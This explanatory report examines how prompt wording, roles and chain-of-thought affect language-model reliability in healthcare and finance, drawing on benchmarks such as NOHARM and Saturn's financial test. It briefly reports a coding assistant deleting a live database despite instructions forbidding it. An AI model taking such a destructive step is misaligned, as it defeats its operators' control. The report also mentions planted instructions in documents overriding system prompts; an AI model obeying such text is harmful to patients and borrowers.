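# How prompts affect the reliability of language models in healthcare and finance

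## What reliability means and why organisations use prompts to control it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what is likely to come next from the text it has been given. Its prompt is all the text it receives before it answers. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual, narrower definition of a prompt as a description in ordinary language of the task the model should perform. In a hospital or a bank, the prompt normally contains much more than this, including documents and instructions that the person asking never sees.

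Healthcare and financial organisations now rely on language models for everyday work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them, and *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes AI as fast becoming a central part of the world's financial system. A bad answer can keep a patient at home during a heart attack or prevent a family from getting a mortgage. Organisations usually try to prevent bad answers by writing better instructions for the model, and how well this can work depends on how the model uses those instructions.

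### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

Suppose a patient writes that her chest has felt tight since the morning, and the model has so far replied "You should". For the next token, it gives "call" a probability of 0.7 and "rest" a probability of 0.3. If ten patients send this message, about three will get a reply that begins by telling them to rest. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so those replies will probably go on to explain why resting is sensible, which means that one token sampled early can determine the advice.

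Operators can reduce this randomness by setting a number called the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. Answers still vary, however. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

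The cause is that the server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with traffic, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, so the advice a patient receives can depend on how many other people are using the server. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a small early difference grows into a different line of reasoning.

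### Accuracy, consistency, prompt sensitivity and severity

For a hospital or a lender, a reliable system gives acceptable answers across cases, wordings, repeated runs and users, and rarely makes severe errors. A single score cannot measure all of these properties.

Accuracy is the share of cases with an acceptable answer. An assistant that copies the applicant's income correctly from 95 out of 100 loan files is 95% accurate on that item. Consistency is how closely the answers agree when the assistant is run repeatedly on the same case. If it reads one file five times and reports a debt-to-income ratio of 38% four times and 43% once, it is inconsistent, whatever the true ratio is. Prompt sensitivity is how much the answer changes when the prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. For example, an assistant might advise calling an ambulance in response to "My chest has felt tight since this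 morning, should I come in?" but offer an appointment next week in response to "Should I come in? Chest tight since this morning". Severity is how serious the consequences of an error are. An accuracy score does not measure severity, because it counts a draft with the wrong opening hours and a draft that tells a patient on blood thinners to sleep off a blow to the head as one error each.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure such properties separately. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the system succeeds every time or fails every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that the system performs well. A task with four successes out of five scores only 0.36.

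To measure prompt sensitivity, they reworded each task five ways and divided the accuracy on the reworded versions by the original accuracy, capping the result at 1. If rewording breaks five cases in a hundred and fixes five others, this ratio stays at 1 although ten outcomes have changed. The flip rate, which counts the cases whose answer changes after a change that should not matter, would include all ten. They left severity out of their overall average because a system can behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1% and still average well.

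Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. The tasks were general research and airline customer service, so the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic or a credit department. However, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which is relevant to lenders.

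Wu and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in medicine. They took 100 real requests from physicians for specialist advice and had doctors prepare 1,000 variants, changing details that should not affect the recommendation. Every model did worse on the variants. The models' responses already had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

### The parts of a deployed prompt

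Two invented assistants serve as examples from here on. One drafts replies to patients' messages for a clinician to check and send. The other summarises loan applications for a credit officer, who decides whether to approve them. A finished prompt for either would have five parts.

| Part | Patient-message assistant | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Who will read the draft, what it must include, what it must leave to the clinician | What to report, what to leave to the credit officer |
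| Examples | Past messages with replies that clinicians approved | A past application with a summary that an officer accepted |
| Supplied documents | Medication list, recent results, the clinic's advice sheets | Payslips, bank statements, the lending policy |
| User message | The patient's own words | The officer's request |
| Output format | A draft reply and a level of urgency | Fixed fields for income, debts, ratio and missing papers |

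The organisation writes the system prompt, which usually contains the instructions, examples and output format. Users normally do not see it. For each request, software adds the documents and the user's message. Special markers separate these pieces, but the model calculates its probabilities from all of them as one sequence of tokens. A sentence in a patient's message or a scanned bank statement can therefore counteract the hospital's or bank's instructions.

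### Why organisations choose prompts

The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, or training the model further on an organisation's own examples. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it calculates probabilities. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Prompt Engineering* describes it as the easiest and most common way to adapt a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation that fine-tuning needs expensive hardware, plenty of labelled data and hours or days of computing, and may have to be repeated for a new version of the underlying model. Many clinics and banks use prompts because they rent a model whose weights the vendor keeps closed, so the input text is most of what they can change.

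A prompt can also include an organisation's own rules. In *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) contrast the question "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" with one about a 50-year-old man who has heart disease and stage 3 kidney disease and cannot tolerate metformin, the standard first drug. The longer question asks for alternatives under two named guidelines from 2023. A bank can likewise include its lending policy in a prompt, stating the highest debt-to-income ratio it allows and the proofs of income it accepts. However, naming a guideline is weaker than pasting in its text, because with only the name, the model has to rely on what it retained from training. Liu and colleagues tell clinicians to check the output against the literature and trusted databases.

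Prompts are written in ordinary language, so a compliance officer can read them without knowing how to interpret a model's weights. Anthropic counts this transparency among the advantages of prompting. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, fairly objects that models follow these prompts unevenly, especially over long conversations and with complex instructions, so a prompt's wording may not show how it affects the model. An auditor can learn from the prompt what the organisation intended, but somebody has to test the assistant to find out what it does.

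Organisations also use prompts because they can change them quickly. A team can rewrite a prompt in the morning and try it in the afternoon. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in a large New York health system whose software drafted replies to patients. After the health system refined its prompt, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. The study was observational, and a used draft is not necessarily a safe one, but few other changes to a clinical system are so easy to make. Prompts are also easy to change carelessly. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing patient-message tools before release, treats every prompt as a numbered version so that a team can reproduce the results of earlier wordings.

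### Why an instruction is not a rule

An instruction works like any other text in the prompt, by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. In the earlier example of the patient with the tight chest, adding "Tell anyone with chest symptoms to call emergency services" might cut the probability of "rest" from 0.3 to 0.01. That is a large improvement, but about ten out of 1,000 such messages would still get the wrong draft.

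Program code applies a rule every time, but only to cases a programmer can specify. The hospital's software could hold every draft reply to a message containing the word "chest" until a nurse has read it. It would still miss the patient who writes "pressure under my ribs", which the model might well have recognised. A prompt can cover cases that nobody specified, but it can't guarantee that the model will handle them correctly.

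*SyRuP* (2026), which proposes a way to make models follow system prompts more closely, notes that a model follows the prompt "solely through conditioning" and that adherence often slips as prompts grow more complex. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured compliance in conversations where the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. When the prohibition was simply worded, models complied with the system prompt 78.3% of the time on average. A stricter wording, which explicitly rejected attempts to override it, raised compliance to 93.2%, but the strictest wording lowered it to 85.0%.

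That average combines models that moved in opposite directions. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% with the stricter wording to 41.1% with the strictest, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%, so more emphatic wording is not a dependable remedy. GPT 5.4 went from 98.4% with the simple wording to 100% with the stricter one, which shows that a good model with a good instruction can pass such a test without a failure. But the comparison used 99 base scenarios and would probably miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand conversations.

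Vendors give similar advice. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's guide to its programming assistant, says that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. The model will obey most of the time but may fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or when a document contains planted instructions. It also tends to follow instructions less strictly as their number grows. Anthropic recommends code that inspects actions and blocks forbidden ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case without such a block, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

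In medicine, Berghea and colleagues describe similar guardrails, programmed limits that can stop a system from giving exact drug doses and refer the user to a physician. Likewise, if only the credit officer's login can approve a loan, no wording in any document can make the loan assistant approve one.

### The two assistants and their first prompts

The patient-message assistant has many real counterparts. NYU Langone reports that messages sent through American patient portals rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, and clinicians have to answer them. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, clinicians use Art, a tool from the major electronic health records supplier Epic, to draft notes explaining test results, then review and edit the drafts. HIT Consultant reports Epic's own figure that more than 85% of its customers actively use its AI, but this covers far more than message drafting.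 *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that UC San Diego Health patients use themselves inside the portal.

It is less clear how well the drafting works. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them before sending. Draft quality seems to depend heavily on how a hospital sets up the system. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing the source of each draft. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for two systems that the institution managed itself. The ratings measured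 clinicians' perceptions of quality and did not establish that any of the drafts were safe.

Someone setting up the invented assistant in a hurry might write this:

> You are a helpful doctor. Answer the patient's message in a friendly, reassuring way. Be accurate.

The prompt would produce pleasant replies, and many of them would be fine. But "reassuring" makes soothing words more likely even when alarm is the right response, and "be accurate" gives the model no facts to work from. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists urgency, warning symptoms, treatment instructions, reading level and translation as needing particular care in such drafts, along with a clear route for passing a message to a person. The prompt mentions none of these. It also doesn't indicate that a clinician will read the draft first, so nothing in it leads the model to flag anything for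 the clinician.

Lenders use similar systems. In May 2026 the Canadian bank TD announced an AI agent for mortgage and home-equity applications (TD, 2026). According to Banking Exchange, the agent takes under three minutes, down from an average of 15 hours, to sort the client's documents, calculate income, check figures against policy requirements, look for discrepancies and write a summary memo for the underwriter. *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work* (Lucy, 2026) reports that the New Jersey bank credits a similar agent with a 60% cut in the time its document tasks take. Both figures come from the banks and measure speed, not how often a memo is wrong. People mostly make the larger judgements. An accounting adviser told Thomson Reuters in July 2026 that banks use AI for routine work on loan files, such as matching terms between documents, but typically not to decide how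 much to set aside for bad loans.

A first prompt for the invented loan assistant might read:

> You are an expert loan officer. Summarise this application and say whether the applicant is a good risk. Keep it short.

This prompt has the model make a judgement that belongs to the credit officer, but gives it no lending policy to apply. It does not specify whether "income" means pay before or after tax, or what to do when a payslip and a bank statement conflict. The instruction "Keep it short" makes omissions more likely, and the model could leave out the missed payment that the officer most needs to see.

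## Deciding which errors matter and how often models make them

Both of the hasty prompts above would produce some bad drafts, but neither the clinic nor the bank has set a standard for how many is too many. A team that writes its standard before the prompt can judge every version of the prompt by it, rather than being tempted afterwards to accept whatever the model already does.

### Listing and grading the errors

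The work starts with a list of the ways an answer could go wrong. An error of omission leaves out an action that the person needed, and an error of commission recommends an action that nobody should take. It helps to look for the two separately, because people tend to think first of wrong statements and forget about missing ones. A short list for the two invented assistants might look like this:

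| Assistant | Error | Kind | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | Doesn't tell a patient with a tight chest to call emergency services | Omission | Severe |
| Patient messages | Suggests ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease | Commission | Moderate |
| Patient messages | Gives the wrong opening hours | Commission | Mild |
| Loan summaries | Leaves out a missed payment | Omission | Severe |
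| Loan summaries | Counts one debt twice | Commission | Severe |
| Loan summaries | Reports a payslip as missing when it is in the file | Commission | Mild |

Clinicians and credit officers should grade how serious each error is, since they know what happens after it. Counting a debt twice, for example, could lead a lender to refuse a family a mortgage, even though it looks like a clerical slip.

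The team then identifies what would happen without the assistant. For the patient messages, a clinician would write each reply from scratch, perhaps a day later. The credit officer would read the whole loan file and sometimes miss things. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a pension might otherwise pay an adviser or get no help. The same error rate can be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another.

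Finally, the team sets a tolerable error rate for each grade of severity. To choose realistic rates, it needs to know how often current models make such errors.

### How the NOHARM benchmark grades medical advice

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a method of scoring. NOHARM, a benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, applies most of these steps to medicine. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice and the specialist answers from the patient's record. The researchers narrowed 4,356 consultations to 100, ten in each of ten specialties. They changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients.

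To list the possible errors, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations in every case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

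A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, which the doctor should take, and an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 3 or less, which the doctor should not take. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, so neither recommending them nor leaving them out counts as an error. Errors are mild for actions rated 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise it counts as moderate.

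The benchmark combines these errors into a severity-weighted F1 score. Precision is the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommends. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. In the weighted version, a mild action counts as 1, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24.

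Take a simple urinary infection, for which a doctor should test the urine, prescribe an antibiotic and explain when to come back. Suppose the physicians rate the antibiotic 9, the other two actions 8 and an unnecessary scan 3. Two models each recommend the scan and leave out one appropriate action:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out | Advice on when to come back | The antibiotic |
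| Unweighted precision and recall | 2/3 and 2/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 |
| Unweighted F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted precision | 32/33 = 0.97 | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| Weighted recall | 32/40 = 0.80 | 16/40 = 0.40 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Without weights the models look equally good, although only one of them treats the infection.

Wu and colleagues tried a range of weights and chose the lowest that kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't estimate how much patients suffer. Taken literally, they make 24 mild errors as bad as one severe error, yet no clinic would accept a missed heart attack to avoid giving out the wrong opening times 24 times. The score is useful for comparing models or prompts, but a clinic also needs a separate limit on severe errors.

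### What the benchmark found

The main comparison covered 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they search medical sources and answer from the passages they find. Across these systems, the rate of potential severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates.

The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The weakest system reduced that share by about a third and the best by more than nine-tenths. Doing nothing is a fair comparison for a patient who can't get a specialist's opinion, but it is too easy a test for the patient-message assistant, because a clinician would otherwise answer those messages.

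Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A sensible plan that lacks one essential test contains nothing that looks wrong, and Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. A wrong recommendation is easier to question. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with preventive drugs. A doctor who knows about the reaction might well question Gemini's plan.

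A prompt that asked for a complete answer raised the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of the clinical tools.

Specialists made the 1,000 variants by reviewing 20 machine-written changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, and picking ten that left the right advice unchanged. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, though performance dropped less for the clinical tools than for the general-purpose models. A hospital that tests its assistant only on tidy cases will therefore probably underestimate its error rate.

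An automated grader, a language model that scores other models' answers, matched each answer to the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably have left to the doctor. This strict grading raises the error rates, while requiring all three physicians to call an error severe lowers the rate of severe errors.

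The rates also measure potential harm, because no patient received the advice. An error would injure someone only if a clinician followed the plan without correcting it and the feared consequence then occurred. Wu and colleagues say their figures describe performance on the selected cases, not rates of real clinical events.

The cases were mostly puzzling, low-urgency outpatient problems. A patient-message assistant would see many easier requests, such as repeat prescriptions, which should lower its error rate. But patients often leave out facts that a referring doctor would include, which could raise it. The NOHARM range gives the clinic a reason to measure severe omissions in its own messages, but can't replace that measurement.

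### How an AI can beat doctors and still give dangerous advice

Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in *Science* in October 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that work together. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) compares them to a panel of doctors discussing a case. The system starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive.

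Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

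These results are compatible with NOHARM because the two benchmarks measure different things. Microsoft's has one expected diagnosis per case. NOHARM has an average of 42 rated actions per case, and a single bad omission puts a case in the severe group. For example, a model could get full marks for diagnosing a blood clot in the lung, but then recommend a blood thinner without checking whether the patient is already bleeding, which could kill the patient.

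Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms (reported in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). Doctors use that list to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first.

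MAI-DxO could also ask for missing facts, whereas NOHARM's models had to advise from one written request. Prompting an assistant that answers in one step does not give it MAI-DxO's chance to ask for more information.

The comparisons differ too. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. The system outperformed lone generalists on very hard cases but still got 17% of diagnoses wrong, and the accuracy score doesn't show how many of those errors were dangerous. In NOHARM, leading models scored higher than the generalist physicians in its trial but still made potentially severe errors.

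Neither study measured what happened to patients. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston use MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with physicians', but has given no start date.

### Error rates in consumer finance

A widely reported test of chatbots' financial advice comes from Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to more than 750 financial advice firms. Saturn designed the test and has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers gain when people distrust general chatbots and turn to advisers. The figures are still useful to readers who know how Saturn graded the answers.

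*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test in which Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, running each question five times. The questions covered subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The 17 models still on the market gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time.

The rate varied widely with the question and the model:

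| Questions and models | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| Easiest questions, with no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, with interacting tax rules and precise figures | 88% |
| All questions, free models | 63% |
| All questions, paid models | 49% |
| All questions, best model (Claude Opus 5) | 39% |
| Hard questions, best model (Claude Opus 5) | 67% |

Some models failed 99% of the time on the harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

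Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. A model that gets most details right can still fail often under this standard. Suppose an answer needs eight items and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all eight right is 0.9⁸, or 43%, which happens to be Saturn's overall pass rate. With 20 items it falls to 12%, the pass rate on the hard questions. The item counts are invented, but they show that "wrong 57% of the time" need not mean that most of what the chatbots wrote was false.

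Strict grading suits some questions better than others. Someone who isn't told the deadline for a tax claim can lose the whole claim, but omitting a general warning may make no difference. The error rate would be more informative with severity grades like NOHARM's.

Gulati, Singhania and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used a more forgiving measure. They asked five AI systems questions about Indian companies and checked each number in the answers against company filings and other official disclosures. Accuracy was the share of these numbers that were correct, so an answer with nine correct figures and one wrong one would score 90% but fail under Saturn's rule. SuperInvesting scored highest, averaging 8.96 out of 10, but it is the specialised product named in the paper's full title, so this is weak evidence for choosing it over the others.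 The benchmark scored completeness separately.

These two tests cover different work, and neither covers summaries of loan files. Randall also cites a warning from Macabacus, a software company, that most finance firms have sent a client an AI-generated error. A lender can't use that either, because it is about how many firms have sent at least one error, and a firm that has sent 100,000 documents is likely to have done so at almost any error rate. The lender needs the number of errors per file, measured on the kind of file it handles.

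The right comparison also depends on what the user would have done without AI. Randall cites an EY report from April 2026 in which 49% of respondents had used AI to help with saving or investing in the previous six months. A chatbot answer that leaves out a tax limit may be a bad substitute for users who could have paid a competent adviser, but it might be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have guessed. Saturn's failure rate can't show whether chatbots do better than these alternatives, because the published results give no rate for advisers or for people working without help.

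### Turning a rate into a limit

Percentages become easier to judge as numbers of people. At Saturn's average rate, 10,000 answers would include about 5,700 failures. Applying the company's breakdown of error types gives these approximate counts:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 2,115 |
| Leaves out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 1,049 |
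| Invents a rule | 6.1% | 348 |
| Relies on outdated regulation | 2.3% | 131 |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 2,058 |

A second chatbot could also fail 5,700 times but invent rules in 3,000 of those answers. Both chatbots would be 43% accurate, but far more of the second one's users could act on a tax allowance that doesn't exist.

The same thing can happen when a clinic compares two prompts. Suppose each produces acceptable drafts 95% of the time, leaving 500 errors in 10,000 drafts. With the first prompt, 480 errors are mild, 15 moderate and five severe. With the second, 300 are mild, 100 moderate and 100 severe. Under NOHARM's weights, the first prompt's errors total 720 and the second's total 3,500. A team looking only at accuracy would rate the prompts equally, although the second produces 20 times as many severe errors.

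Suppose the clinic sends 10,000 replies a year and will accept at most one severe error a year reaching a patient. If its clinicians catch nine out of ten severe errors when they check the drafts, the assistant can make at most ten, a rate of 0.1%. If they are rushed and catch only half, it can make at most two. The acceptable error rate for the prompt therefore depends on how well clinicians check the drafts, which the clinic should also measure. Confirming a rate this low will take thousands of test cases.

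Before rejecting an assistant that exceeds the limit on severe errors, the clinic should check whether clinicians writing without drafts meet the same limit. If they make 20 severe errors in 10,000 replies and only five get through with the assistant, using the assistant is safer, even though it exceeds the limit of one. The clinic might then use it while continuing to improve the prompt.

For the loan assistant, the bank needs separate limits for understated and overstated debts. Suppose the assistant understates applicants' debts in 50 files and overstates them by the same amounts in another 50. The average error is zero, but 50 applicants may get loans they can't repay and 50 may be refused loans they could have afforded. The bank will eventually see missed payments from the first group, but it never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, so it has to check refused files to enforce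 the limit on overstated debts.

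## Choosing roles, reasoning steps and examples

Once the clinic and the bank have set limits on errors, they can start rewriting their instructions. Guides to prompting commonly recommend three additions. A role prompt tells the model to answer as, for example, a cardiologist or a credit analyst. A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Few-shot examples are worked question-and-answer pairs for the model to follow. Recent tests in medicine and finance have found that each can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

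### Role prompts

Both of the hasty prompts begin with a role ("You are a helpful doctor" and "You are an expert loan officer"). Naming a profession is meant to steer the model towards the relevant part of the varied text it learned from. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Primer* (2026), a guide for people who price insurance, suggests telling the model that it is an expert in pricing car insurance at a California insurer.

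That description includes two useful facts, that the question concerns car insurance and that Californian law applies. But a prompt could include those facts without calling the model an expert, and the word "expert" adds no information about the case.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested whether giving a model a role helps it answer medical questions. Five models, each small enough to run on an ordinary computer, were given 200 questions from each of three datasets. MedQA questions come from the American medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA questions come from Indian medical entrance exams. Each PubMedQA question comes with the abstract of a research paper and is answered yes, no or maybe. Each model answered every question in five wordings, one of which told it to respond as a practising physician.

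The study's abstract reports that the role lowered accuracy for every model on every dataset, but the detailed results are more mixed. This table compares the role prompt with the original wording for the four models that their developers had trained to follow instructions:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | −18.0 points | −14.5 points | +5.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.5 | −8.5 | +5.5 |
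| Gemma 2 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −11.5 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

The role lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both gains were on PubMedQA, where the prompt contains the evidence.

Some of the losses may come from the scoring. Hariprasad limited answers to ten tokens and counted any answer without a valid option as wrong. A model told to act as a senior physician could easily use all ten tokens introducing itself. Phi-3 Mini gave no valid option in 105 of its 1,000 MedQA answers, and Hariprasad says these failures seemed to depend on the style of the prompt. That model got 36 fewer answers right with the role, so invalid answers could explain the whole drop. The results are a good reason to avoid roles when a small model has to give a very short answer, but they are weaker evidence about a large model drafting a letter.

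A role may also change which kind of error a model makes. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 26 yes-or-no questions from a guideline on saving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. They asked each question three times a day for three days, with and without the line "You are an experienced endodontist" (a specialist in root canals).

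Every model was right more than 90% of the time. With the role, Gemini's rate of wrongly rejecting statements that the guideline supports rose from 3.7% to 10.2%, while its rate of wrongly accepting unsupported statements stayed at 1.6%. DeepSeek's rate of wrong acceptances fell from 10.3% to 6.3%, and it made no wrong rejections. A wrong rejection could lead a dentist to perform an unnecessary root canal, and a wrong acceptance could lead one to preserve dead tissue.

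None of these changes was statistically significant. Gemini's percentages correspond to four and eleven errors in 108 answers. Each question was asked nine times, so a single difficult question could account for the increase, and the study can't establish that the role made Gemini more likely to reject a treatment. The results still give the clinic a reason to count omissions and commissions separately when it tests a role, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other.

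### How a role changes the reading of a financial document

Lenders have another reason to be careful with roles. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies. For each report, a model produced two scores between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). One was meant to be a neutral reading of the evidence, and the other could reflect a particular investor's aims. The neutral score should stay the same whatever role the model is given.

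The neutral score often changed with the role the model played. A model playing a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, tended to give a more negative score. This might be because the role makes the software search for different passages in the report, or makes the model interpret the same passages differently.

To separate these effects, the researchers first let the role influence both the search and the reading. They then ran a single neutral search and gave every role the same passages. The share of the effect due to interpretation is the shift in the neutral score with identical passages divided by the original shift. For example, if a role moves the score by 0.20 at first and by 0.14 with identical passages, the share is 0.14 ÷ 0.20, or 70%. The share averaged 69% across the twelve models, so controlling the search would remove less than a third of the effect.

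The researchers got better results by telling the model that it was a neutral analyst and describing the investor's attitude as a fact about the user. When they replaced the short-seller role with a user who wanted protection from losses, the remaining shift typically fell by 73%. In one case, DeepSeek V3.1 read a report from the chip maker AMD, whose revenue had risen by 93% in a year. With the cautious user described in the prompt, the model gave a neutral score of +0.30 and a personalised score of −0.20, which kept most of the user's caution out of its reading of the evidence. In a smaller check with one model, roles also had more influence than user descriptions in medical and legal tasks.

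These figures come from the four roles with the strongest effects, all of which imply a view about risk or investment. A plain "loan officer" might shift the answer less. The neutral score is also only a reference point, so a shift away from it isn't necessarily a mistake. But the question in the hasty loan prompt, whether the applicant is "a good risk", can be interpreted in many ways. If the bank lends cautiously and tells the model it is a cautious lender, that could change how the model describes the evidence before the credit officer has seen any of it.

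### Asking for reasoning steps

The usual way to request a chain of thought is to add "Think step by step" to the prompt. This can help because each token depends on the text before it. If the model first writes that a patient takes blood thinners, that sentence can influence the advice that follows. The technique has worked well on mathematics and logic problems, where an answer often depends on several intermediate results. However, a mistake in the reasoning can influence the answer in the same way.

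Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested chain-of-thought prompting on MedGemma, Google's family of medical models. They gave the version with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, 4,183 questions from MedMCQA. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with an instruction to give just the letter | 47.6% |
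| Question and options alone | 43.0% |
| Chain of thought | 41.9% |
| Three examples with chain of thought | 40.8% |
| Three examples | 35.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones, compared with asking directly. The net loss was 238 correct answers, or 5.7 percentage points, but the outcome changed on 1,262 questions, almost a third of the total.

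Some of the new errors were dangerous. One question was about poisoning by organophosphates, chemicals used in some pesticides. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the poison and named atropine as the antidote, but it then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

Another example suggests that the experiment itself caused some of the errors. The question described a six-month-old with a thick white patch inside the cheek. When asked directly, the model correctly answered D, candidiasis (thrush). With chain of thought, it began with option A, tuberculosis, which it described as rare in children, and was still discussing option B when it reached the experiment's limit of 256 tokens. The scoring program recorded its answer as A.

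The program took the first valid letter in the response as the answer, so reasoning that began with "A) Tuberculosis" could count as a choice of A. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the program failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of chain-of-thought answers, but that figure would not include cases like this one, where it did find a letter. When they skipped the written answer and compared the model's probabilities for the four letters, accuracy rose to 51.8%, which also suggests that some errors arose in producing or extracting the answer.

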